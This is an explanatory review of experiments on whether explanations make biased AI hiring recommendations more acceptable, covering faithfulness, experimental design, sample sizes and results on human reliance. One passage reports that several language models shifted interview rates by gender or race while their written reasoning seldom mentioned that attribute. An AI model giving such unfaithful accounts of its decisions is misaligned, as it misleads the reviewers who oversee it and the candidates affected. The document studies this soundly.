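# Do explanations make biased AI hiring recommendations more acceptable? Experiments on gender and ethnic bias

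## The question and the terms it needs

Employers use AI systems to sort job applications and recommend candidates, but a human reviewer usually makes the final decision. Some recommendations favour one gender or ethnic group, and some come with an explanation, such as which qualifications counted most. A small number of experiments, mostly from human-computer interaction research, test whether these explanations make a biased recommendation seem fairer and easier to follow, or help the reviewer spot the bias and decide against it.

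Suppose a reviewer has to choose between a male and a female applicant. A score sheet rates both from 2 to 10 on experience, references, soft skills and education. He has better references (8 to her 6), she has better education (8 to his 6), and they tie on the rest, so they are equally qualified on paper. The AI recommends the man. One version of the screen shows only the recommendation, another adds "stronger references", and a third adds "gender: male". The same program runs behind all three screens, and it always recommends the man when a man and a woman compete. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, used a program much like this in a hiring experiment, along with a version that always picked the woman.

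A recommendation is biased if it depends on a candidate's gender or ethnicity, directly or through something correlated with it, and not only on qualifications. Picking the man is not a mistake in itself here, since either applicant would be suitable. The recommendation is biased because it would flip if the two applicants swapped genders and kept their scores. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" in a similarly descriptive way, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute, and leaves open whether the shift is unfair in a given setting.

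The program in the example prefers the man only for illustration. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs with realistic details about the employer and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates, consistently favouring women over men and Black over White candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes pro-female scoring as widespread among current language models, though it also cites work in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. In the best-known older case, described by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Amazon withdrew a recruiting program that had learned from CVs mostly sent in by men and, as a result, marked down those containing words such as "women's".

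A proxy is an attribute that is not gender or ethnicity but is correlated with it, such as membership of a women's chess club. Some proxies are obvious without outside knowledge. Fahimi and colleagues imagine a rejection letter that lists attendance at an "all-female college" as one of three decisive facts. Their lending example is harder to recognise. A bank turns down an applicant partly because she has no real estate loan, and only a reader who knows about the historical gap in property ownership between men and women would suspect that gender is involved. Proxies can also remain after a résumé is anonymised. Karvonen and Marks added one line to résumés without names, mentioning an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a predominantly White one, and that was enough to bias the models.

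### What an explanation can be

In these experiments, an explanation is any reason shown with a recommendation, whether or not it is the true one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. In the example, "Gender: male" is faithful because gender produced the recommendation. "Stronger references" is unfaithful because the program never used the references, even though the man's really are stronger. The paper describes a judge who believes the explanation given with a prediction about reoffending, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination.

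Anyone can check faithfulness directly when a decision follows a one-line rule, but not when it comes from a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe the model's decision process and have to rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

Explanations also differ in form. A feature explanation shows the words or attributes that counted most towards a recommendation. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) highlighted the most predictive words in short biographies. Other experiments draw a bar for each attribute, pointing towards one outcome or the other. Both added lines in the example are feature explanations with only one item each.

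A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the other candidate to be recommended. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from feature rankings, which explain a predicted score. In the example, a counterfactual might read "if her references had been stronger, the AI would have recommended her". Kuhl and Bush generated such sentences by finding a qualification on which the passed-over candidate had scored lower. For mixed pairs the sentence was always false, because under the program's rule no reference score would have made the program recommend her.

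Both of these forms are local, meaning they each explain one recommendation. A global explanation describes how the system works overall, for example "the system compares experience, references, soft skills and education with the requirements of the post". A reviewer learns nothing about this man and this woman from it.

The remaining form is the free-text reason, a paragraph that a language model writes to justify its choice. It reads the most like a colleague's argument, but it isn't guaranteed to be faithful to how the model decided. Arcuschin and colleagues had seven language models decide whether to interview candidates, changed one attribute at a time, and examined the cases where the decision flipped. In several models, gender or race shifted interview rates by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, while the written reasoning seldom or never mentioned that attribute.

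### Four meanings of "acceptable"

Accepting a recommendation can mean several things, and experiments that seem to contradict each other have often measured different ones. Perceived fairness is how fair people say a recommendation or system is, usually on a rating scale. Uptake is the share of recommendations that people follow. Noticing the bias means realising that gender or ethnicity plays a part in the recommendations. Kuhl and Bush tested for this with an open question about whether participants had noticed anything about the tool. The outcome gap is the difference between groups in the human's final decisions, or in the errors in those decisions.

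An explanation can change how fair a reviewer thinks a system is without changing her decision. A reviewer who already meant to hire the man may read "stronger references" and rate the system fairer than she would have without the explanation, but her decision stays the same. Another reviewer may read "gender: male", recognise the bias and rate the system unfair, but still follow it because he assumes it has information he lacks. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment on loans with 350 people, in which explanations that showed gender made participants more aware of the unfairness but made their decisions less fair.

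Uptake and the outcome gap also need not change together. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, 14 of every 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman, and the other six were two men or two women. If an explanation made people more compliant only in those six pairs, uptake would rise but the gap between men and women would not change. Conversely, a reviewer who tires of the explanations and starts choosing at random will narrow the gap without suspecting that gender mattered.

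An override is a decision against the recommendation. It is corrective if the recommendation was wrong and detrimental if it was right. This distinction doesn't apply when two applicants are equally good, but it does when the man has clearly better scores. A reviewer who has seen "gender: male" once and always picks the woman from then on will reject some men who were stronger candidates. Schoeffer and colleagues found that participants with a low opinion of the system's fairness overrode it more often, but were no better at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones.

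Many studies measure trust instead of any of the four. Trust is an attitude towards the whole system that builds up over time. People may follow a system they distrust because they are in a hurry, or ignore one they trust because they feel sure of themselves. Results on trust are therefore indirect evidence about uptake, and even less direct evidence about the outcome gap. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022), a conceptual paper, traces the path from explanations through perceived fairness and reliance to the fairness of outcomes, and notes that earlier research had examined only parts of it.

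### Why hiring, and why a human reviewer

Hiring suits this kind of experiment because the method existed long before AI hiring tools. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published a field experiment that used identical résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names, according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). Researchers can use the same method, holding qualifications fixed and changing the group, to test an AI system or a person who reads its advice. There is also a legal reason to run such tests, since New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and the European Union's AI Act classifies these tools as high-risk.

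Human review is the usual answer to concerns about bias. According to survey figures in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools say they reject no applicant without it. Some evidence supports this approach. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone. More deliberation was associated with fairer lists. But those recruiters saw no recommendation, and the callback experiment shows that people discriminate without one. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, warn that a biased recommendation can sway even people who think poorly of it, and they want policy on human review to account for that.

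If the reviewer is the safeguard against biased recommendations, giving them an explanation seems an obvious way to help. The two predictions differ on whether it does.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that explanations make a biased choice seem legitimate. A reviewer who is told that a candidate has "stronger references" has a respectable reason to agree and can repeat it to a colleague. Kuhl and Bush worry that counterfactual explanations, by presenting a logical-looking alternative scenario, may make people more willing to accept a suggestion that conflicts with their own judgment. The explanation doesn't have to be good. In 1978 the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said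 "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

Researchers call such an empty reason a placebic or placebo explanation. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no reasons, ten saw empty reasons (the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm"), and ten saw real reasons. Two people who saw no reasons agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty reasons and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody who saw no reasons chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were tiny, and an exact test comparing zero of ten with four of ten gives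 a p-value of about 0.09, so the salad result is only weak evidence.

Later work has not settled the matter. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. Participants were as satisfied with an AI agent that gave empty reasons as with one that gave useful ones, although only the useful reasons improved their choices. But those given empty reasons were no more satisfied with the practice session than those given none, whereas a placebo effect would have made them more satisfied. The paper also describes an earlier study in which empty reasons raised trust only when they seemed to come from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus reasons than when it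 gave none.

Explanations with real content also have a mixed record. Every format in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) increased trust, but full explanations lowered it in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026). *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports no gain in trust in any condition. None of these tasks involved choosing between people, and the photocopier result held for small favours. People may well scrutinise a hiring decision more closely than they did these tasks and favours.

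The opposite prediction is that explanations expose the bias. A reviewer who sees "gender: male" given as a reason can recognize the bias and override the recommendation. *Monetizing Explainable AI* argues that gendered words could have revealed the discrimination in Amazon's program if they had kept turning up in its counterfactual explanations. Some evidence also suggests that explanations can make people more careful in general. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study in which counterfactual explanations cut over-reliance on the AI by 21% compared with feature explanations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in parole decisions. The explanations slightly improved the decisions, but the experiment found no significant drop in automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine.

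Exposure works only if the explanation is faithful and the reviewer reads it, recognises a proxy as a proxy, and is willing to act. Recruiting News Network's *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough* describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people often skipped an explanation that could have shown whether race or gender had influenced the decision, especially when their own bonus depended on repayment.

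The legitimacy prediction would gain support if, compared with participants who see the same recommendations without reasons (the no-explanation group), people who see reasons follow biased recommendations more often, rate them as fairer, and end up with a wider outcome gap, but don't notice the bias more often. If an empty reason has the same effect, the mere presence of a reason is enough to produce it. Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo group to test this. The exposure prediction would gain support if more people notice the bias, override the biased recommendations specifically, and end up with a narrower gap. A general drop in uptake, across biased and unbiased recommendations, would support neither prediction, because the explanations might simply have annoyed people. Both predictions could also hold for different screens if more participants choose the man when the reason is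 "stronger references" and fewer do when it is "gender: male".

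## How to build an experiment that can answer the question

An experiment needs four groups to distinguish these predictions. Two groups see the same biased recommendations, one with reasons and one without. The other two see unbiased recommendations, also one with reasons and one without.

The figures below are invented. Everyone in the example chooses between an equally qualified man and woman. The biased program always recommends the man, and the unbiased one recommends men and women equally often.

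| Uptake (invented figures) | No explanation | Explanation | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased program | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Unbiased program | 78% | 80% | 2 points |

An explanation adds 2 points even when the advice isn't biased, so only 4 of the 6 points are specific to biased advice. Statisticians call this subtraction, (76 − 70) − (80 − 78), a difference in differences.

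Which number matters depends on the question. An employer deciding whether to add explanations to a possibly biased tool should look at the 6 points. At 70% uptake, the man gets 70% of the jobs and the woman 30%, a gap of 40 points. The explanation raises uptake to 76%, which widens the gap to 52 points. Extra compliance with the unbiased program doesn't widen the gap, as long as people follow it equally for men and women. A researcher who claims that explanations make *bias* more acceptable needs the 4 points as evidence.

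Without the two unbiased groups, a researcher who sees the 6 points can't tell whether explanations make only biased advice more acceptable or any advice. The experiments by Kuhl and Bush and by Goyal and colleagues both have this problem. Comparing Kuhl and Bush's two opposite biases shows whether the direction of the bias matters, but it can't show whether explanations have a different effect when the advice is unbiased.

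Other experiments lack the unexplained groups. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals choose job or loan applicants. They compared a discriminatory AI with a fair one, but both always came with an explanation, so the effect of the explanations can't be determined. Wilson and colleagues showed no explanations, so their experiment can only show how far bias spreads. Dropping just the unbiased, unexplained group would also leave the question unanswered, because the researcher would know that people follow explained advice 4 percentage points less often when it is biased (76% against 80%), but not that the gap was 8 points without explanations.

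*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) comes closest to the full design. Participants acted as travel agents and bid for rooms offered by Black and White hosts. Four groups had help from an AI with high or low racial bias, with or without explanations, and a fifth group had no AI. The no-AI group is worth copying because people have preferences of their own. If reviewers without AI already pick the man 55% of the time, the biased program in the example has moved them by 15 points, not 20.

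The difference in differences depends on the scale. Suppose the explanation had raised uptake of the unbiased program from 90% to 93%. In percentage points, it would still add more under bias, 6 against 3. But it would multiply the odds of following the advice by 1.36 under bias and by 1.48 without it, reversing the conclusion. Logistic regression, which Wilson and colleagues used, works with odds. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data and report the plain percentages either way.

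### Matching the candidates

If two candidates are equally qualified, the reviewer has no legitimate reason to prefer one. Matching candidates this way is harder than it seems. Kuhl and Bush kept the average difference in total score near zero, but the standard deviation of the difference was 5 points, and a rough calculation suggests that random pairing would have given about 5.4, so many pairs were not closely matched. Only 130 of their 294 participants had usable pairs for the analysis that required equal totals.

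Two candidates whose qualifications add up to the same total may still not look equal, since one participant cares about experience and another about education. Swapping the candidates' genders for half the participants solves this, because the profile with the better references then belongs to the man as often as to the woman.

Résumés written for an experiment need to be rated by people to check that they are comparable. Wilson and colleagues had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The researchers found that the raters relied on employment dates, so they removed the dates.

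If the two candidates in every pair are equally strong, though, no override can be corrective or detrimental. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using real biographies. Participants saw eight biographies, for example of four surgeons and four physicians, and had to pick out the surgeons. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and each choice was either right or wrong. A design that uses pairs can also have right and wrong choices if the AI sometimes recommends the clearly weaker candidate.

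### Signalling gender or ethnicity

Experiments traditionally use names to signal ethnicity, but names also convey other information. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) reports that 11 of the 18 White first names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback experiment ranked in the top quarter of their group for mothers' education, compared with none of the 14 Black names. People seem to pick up on this, since a human panel in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents, read Black-coded names as lower status 56% of the time. Names also suggest regional origin and when a family immigrated, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) attributes its results to everything a name conveys and not to race alone.

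How much this matters is disputed. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), perceived class varies about as much among names of one race as between races. If employers were reacting to class, they should have treated names of the same race and sex differently, but the paper's field data showed no detectable difference. This is reassuring about employers who skim applications, but less so about participants who study two profiles side by side.

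To limit this problem, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) used first names of similar popularity and gave Hispanic candidates a Hispanic first name and surname, a combination that people recognise about 90% of the time. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) recommends varying the confounded traits separately, for instance by giving both Black and White candidates high-status and low-status backgrounds, though this requires more participants. Researchers should pretest any names with people, because a language model is a poor stand-in for the participants. In *AgentFairBench*, one model read 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status and another read none of them that way.

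A photograph shows a candidate's gender without drawing attention to it, but it also shows age, ethnicity and attractiveness. Kuhl and Bush generated headshots of average-looking people in their thirties, and nothing else on the screen indicated the candidate's gender. If every participant sees the same striking face, their reaction to it can still be mistaken for a gender effect. Wang and colleagues drew each host's photo at random from a face database, which spreads the distinctive features of individual faces across the groups.

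Club membership is a more explicit signal. Wilson and colleagues gave candidates posts in organisations such as a Black Student Union, as well as names. White candidates belonged to a plain "Student Union", because a White label could have evoked supremacist groups. As a result, only the non-White résumés mentioned race, and some reviewers may have reacted to the mention itself or to an impression of political activism. A women's college, which Goyal and colleagues used, is useful instead for testing whether people recognise a proxy.

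The most explicit way to signal gender is a row that reads "gender: female", as in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. Nobody misses it, but it suggests what the researchers are studying. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that such labels were the main cause of bias when language models scored otherwise identical profiles. People might instead respond to the label by guarding against discriminating. For a study of gender, a first name is usually a better compromise between making gender noticeable and hiding the study's purpose.

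### Biasing the recommendation

A program that recommends the man every time gives participants the best chance of noticing the bias and the experiment the best chance of finding an effect. Real tools are rarely that biased, but mild bias is nearly impossible to notice in a short session. An unbiased program that picks at random will recommend the man in at least six of ten mixed pairs 38% of the time, so a participant who sees it recommend six men and four women has little evidence of bias. It will recommend ten men in only one of 1,024 sessions on average. Missing a 60:40 bias in ten pairs is therefore not a sign of carelessness, and ten pairs are too few to test fairly whether an explanation reveals that bias through the pattern of choices.

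Wilson and colleagues used both strengths of bias. They took the moderate level from simulations with real language models, in which the models favoured White over Black candidates for high-status jobs in 83.5% of recommendations.

Testing bias in both directions is worth the extra participants. People may accept recommendations from a program that favours men and resist those from one that favours women, or the reverse. A study that tests only one direction can't distinguish a general willingness to follow biased recommendations from agreement with a preference for that particular group. The two directions need separate results as well as a pooled one, since opposite effects can cancel out when combined.

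Same-group pairs help disguise the study's purpose, because a participant who sees only pairs of a man and a woman will soon suspect a study of gender. Kuhl and Bush included same-gender pairs, for which the program recommended the candidate with the higher total score. Wilson and colleagues added a fifth, unqualified candidate from another ethnic group. Kuhl and Bush's same-gender pairs can't reliably replace the missing unbiased condition, because the same participants saw the biased advice in between, and their opinion of it may have affected how they treated the other recommendations.

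### Simulated or trained AI, true or false explanations

A simulated AI is a rule written by the researcher, so it produces exactly the intended bias, and two versions can differ only in bias. Trained models behave more like real products, but changing their bias can also change their other properties. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from their hiring model to make it fair, its accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, so their two AIs differed in quality as well as in bias. Wang and colleagues used a neater method. They trained two models on the same data and changed one setting, which limits how far the distribution of predicted prices for either race may differ from the overall distribution. They set the limit to 0.005 for the low-bias model and to 1, which is no limit, for the high-bias model.

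With trained models, researchers can also compute explanations from the model itself. Wang and colleagues coloured each attribute by its estimated contribution to the predicted price, then checked by hand that the high-bias model's explanations showed a clear deduction for Black hosts and that the low-bias model's showed almost none. Researchers who want faithful explanations should always make this check.

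An experiment with invented explanations can't show whether accurate ones help people catch a biased recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the 2026 parole experiment, used a random number generator to produce its displays of the AI's ethnic bias, while the recommendations were balanced. Its 48 participants were reacting to a claim about bias that didn't exist, so the experiment can only show how such a warning affects people. An experiment does need false job-related reasons, however, if it is testing whether a respectable excuse makes bias easier to accept.

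Faithful explanations complicate the four-group design. They name gender when the program is biased and leave it out when the program is unbiased, so the explained groups differ both in the program's bias and in whether participants read the word "gender". The difference in differences mixes these two effects. One solution is to give both programs the same type of job-related reason, which isolates the effect of bias. A further group could then see the biased program with its true reason. Researchers should choose the wording themselves rather than leave it to the software, because Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations change how fair people think the AI is.

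### Who decides, and how often

Online workers are numerous and cheap to recruit. Students are easy to reach, but few have hired anyone. Recruiters bring habits and an employer's interests. These matter because, in follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they would put company interests before their own view of fairness. Few research teams can recruit thousands of recruiters, so a sensible compromise is to run the full design online and repeat the most important comparison with recruiters. Real stakes help with either group. Gaudeul and colleagues paid people in the hiring task according to how many sums their chosen applicant had solved.

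Having each participant make only one decision is the cleanest test of an explanation, because no earlier recommendation can influence that decision. But people need to make many decisions to notice a pattern or get used to a tool. An experiment can also put every participant through every condition in varied order, as the parole experiment did. This requires fewer participants, since each one serves as their own comparison. It works badly when an explanation reveals the bias, because a reviewer who has read "gender: male" will remember it on the next screen. Explained and unexplained advice should therefore go to different people.

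### How many people

For one decision per person, the usual approximation for comparing two groups is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of people per group and the *p*'s are the two uptake rates. The 1.96 belongs to a 5% two-sided test and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For 70% and 76%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.1824 = 0.3924 and the denominator is 0.06² = 0.0036, which gives about 855 people per group.

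For the difference in differences, the term in brackets covers all four groups and equals 0.724, and the denominator is 0.04² = 0.0016. The experiment therefore needs about 3,550 people per group, or 14,200 in total. The sample is so large because the calculation includes four uncertain percentages instead of two and divides by the square of a smaller effect.

Repeated decisions reduce these numbers, but by less than one might hope, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the number of people is the figure above multiplied by

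$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

| Decisions per person | Correlation | People per group for the 6 points | People per group for the 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 855 | 3,550 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 140 | 580 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 300 | 1,240 |
| No limit | 0.3 | 255 | 1,065 |

The correlation between decisions by the same participant is rarely known in advance, so a pilot study should estimate it. The analysis must then account for it, for example with a mixed model, which gives each participant their own baseline. Treating 14 decisions from each of 140 people as 1,960 independent decisions would make the results look far more certain than they are.

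The sample-size calculation also has to match the comparison. Kuhl and Bush calculated that they needed 88 people per group, assuming three measurements per person, which suits their before-and-after design. But they could measure uptake only in the phase with the AI, so they can't use that figure to judge how well they could detect a change in uptake.

### Faults that mislead

Asking participants about fairness can change the choices they make afterwards. Before the choices began, Gaudeul and colleagues asked their professionals how much an applicant's gender and nationality mattered to them, showed them a table of their own answers, and told those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These participants were probably more alert to discrimination than a recruiter on an ordinary day. Wilson and colleagues tested a similar effect by having some people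 take a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task. Those people chose candidates who ran against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, though no single comparison was significant. Goyal and colleagues avoided the problem by not mentioning fairness until participants had finished their first ten decisions.

Participants who guess the purpose may try to look unprejudiced. A cover story helps. Wilson and colleagues told participants they were studying whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. An open question at the end shows whether the cover story worked. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, only five people recognised that the study was about AI influence on gender bias. Removing those who guess is risky, because an explanation that lists "gender: male" reveals the purpose. The group shown explanations would therefore lose more people, and they would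 be the ones who had noticed the bias.

The same goes for any exclusion after random assignment. Suppose the explanation has no effect on whether people follow the biased advice, and 700 of 1,000 people follow it in each group. In the explained group, 80 of the people who overrode the advice were so irritated by the reasons that they rushed through the final questionnaire, and the researcher removes them as careless. Uptake in that group is now 700 out of 920, or 76%, so the explanation appears to raise uptake by 6 points.

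Real exclusions are often larger than this. Kuhl and Bush kept 294 of 363 participants, mostly because 52 people contradicted themselves on two questions about the AI that they answered after using it. The losses ranged from 10% in one group to 24% in another. Their groups were also recruited one after another, so differences between recruitment dates could add to this. Wang and colleagues kept 459 of 678 people, partly by excluding anyone who bid below $20, although they were measuring the size of the bids. Wilson and colleagues dropped every trial in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, so the advice may have affected which trials were kept. Attention checks should come before random assignment. If some exclusions have to come later, researchers should also report the result for everyone.

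The last mistake is to read "not significant" as "no effect". With 90 people per group and one decision each, an experiment would detect the 6 points in the example only about 15% of the time. Even if it measured 6 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +19, which rules out very little. Kuhl and Bush found no significant differences in trust and suggested that trust may be more stable than previously assumed. But one of their tests gave p = .072, and a larger sample might have led them to the opposite conclusion.

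Even experiments with all four groups can be misread if researchers compare p-values instead of testing whether the effects differ. With 855 people in each group, the 6-point increase in uptake from explanations is significant when the advice is biased (p = .005), while the 2-point increase when it is unbiased is not (p = .31). The difference between the two increases is not significant (p = .17), so the data don't establish that explanations increase uptake only when the advice is biased. Wang and colleagues report the effect of explanations averaged over both levels of bias, which leaves open whether explanations did more harm when the AI was more biased. To claim that an explanation makes no difference, a researcher has to specify beforehand which effects are too small to matter, perhaps those within 2 points of zero, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

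## How far people follow biased recommendations that come without reasons

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to know how often people follow biased recommendations without one. In experiments where people judge job candidates or employees with an AI's advice, this rate ranges from about 5% to about 90%. It seems to depend largely on whether the reviewer has any other good reason to choose one person over another.

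Earlier research describes two ways people might respond to biased recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists have documented in aviation and healthcare. Selective adherence means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype. If automation bias dominates, people should follow a tool that favours White candidates about as much as one that favours Black candidates, but under selective adherence, how much they follow it should depend on which group it favours.

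### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Wilson and colleagues tested both directions in 2025. They had 528 US residents screen applicants for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper and usher). Each scenario had five male candidates: two White, two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one who wasn't qualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three for interview.

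Everyone did the first scenario without AI. In the next three, the AI marked each candidate as recommended or not, without giving reasons. A neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI either copied the preferences of real language models or reversed them. The researchers removed unusable trials, including 429 affected by an error in how often the AI recommended each group, which left 1,526 scenarios.

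There were three places and two qualified candidates from each group, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated share of scenarios in which White candidates got the majority of places.

| AI's advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
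| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

For well-paid jobs, severely biased recommendations moved people's choices 41 points towards White candidates or 40 points away from them, depending on the direction of the bias. These nearly equal shifts fit automation bias much better than selective adherence. When the bias was moderate, the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The results were similar whether the other candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

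The 90% is the share of scenarios in which White candidates got two of the three places, not the share of recommendations that people followed. In those scenarios, the third place still went to a non-White candidate. Each White candidate therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate about 55%, compared with about 75% for everyone without AI. This 40-point gap between equally qualified people is still very large.

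Wilson and colleagues conclude that people choose equally between groups when they have no AI or a neutral one, but this baseline is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. For well-paid jobs, the estimates are almost identical. For poorly paid jobs, they differ by 12 points, which is not statistically significant but is twice the 6-point effect of an explanation in the earlier invented example. The effect of biased advice is large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty. Of 16 comparisons between biased advice and either neutral advice or none, 13 were significant.

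### People who thought little of the advice

After making their decisions, participants rated how good the recommendations were and how much they had mattered. Having a low opinion of the recommendations only partly protected people from being influenced by them. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, people who called its advice poor were still 45% less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without AI.

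Among people who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that matched the stereotype, favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and others for poorly paid ones, changed choices by only 4% on average. Severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49%. This is the reverse of selective adherence. Wilson and colleagues suggest that stereotypical bias is more obvious and therefore easier to resist.

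That may be right, but this part of the analysis was exploratory, and people rated the recommendations' importance after they had chosen. Someone who had ignored the recommendations would naturally call them unimportant afterwards. In the University of Washington's account of the study, Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any bias, so the experiment can't show what was obvious to them.

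Neither experience with hiring nor knowledge of AI in recruitment helped predict people's choices. The researchers also gave every participant an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words, faces or names into paired categories. Faster sorting when "White" shares a key with "high status" suggests a mental link between the two. Participants' scores didn't predict their choices either.

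Taking the test first seemed to shift people's choices by about 13%. They chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs and Asian candidates less often for poorly paid ones. Since people's scores made no difference, the test may have worked simply by reminding them of stereotypes.

Employers should be careful about the university's proposal to use this as a remedy for biased AI. The 13% is an average over all the scenarios, including those without AI. And if an AI favours Black candidates for a management job, choosing more Black candidates means following its bias. The result suggests that a reminder can make people's choices less stereotypical, but it doesn't show that they become better at resisting a biased tool.

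### Noticing the bias

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked participants whether they had noticed the bias. In their online experiment, 260 German speakers helped fill two posts, AI manager and software developer. Each post had eight male applicants, five of them German and two with Turkish names and photos. An algorithm gave every applicant a score out of 100, which participants could change with a slider. The algorithm then presented two finalists, whom the researchers had chosen in advance.

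Half the participants had a fair algorithm that gave equally qualified applicants nearly equal scores. For the other half, Turkish applicants scored 10 points lower than equally qualified German ones and never reached the final two. At the end, all participants said whether they thought the algorithm had been biased in favour of German applicants.

Only 54 of the 130 people with the biased algorithm said yes, so almost 60% missed the bias. Even 54 may overstate how many detected it, because 15 of the 130 people with the fair algorithm also said yes. If the same 12% of the biased group would have suspected bias regardless, about a third detected it. The question was also leading, so recruiters at work, who aren't asked, would probably notice less.

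People nevertheless corrected some of the bias. They moved scores by an average of 11.8 points with the biased algorithm and 9.5 with the fair one, and more of the movement with the biased algorithm was in the right direction. A rough calculation from the average corrections suggests that, compared with people who had the fair algorithm, those with the biased one closed about 4 points of the 10-point gap between equally qualified German and Turkish applicants. They did this without any explanation, by comparing each score with the qualifications beside it.

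People who made bigger changes to the scores were no more likely to report the bias, so noticing it did not drive these corrections. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants saw that individual scores were wrong without recognising the pattern. For example, someone could raise Mehmet's score because his experience deserved it without realising that the algorithm marked down every Turkish applicant.

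People who reported the bias had a much lower opinion of the algorithm, rating its fairness at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 among those who didn't. They were also more often unhappy with the finalists for the manager's job (80% against 53%) and the developer's (74% against 43%). But they couldn't replace any finalists, so they could express dissatisfaction without having to choose someone else. The ratings also came at the end, so people who already distrusted the algorithm may have been more inclined to call it biased.

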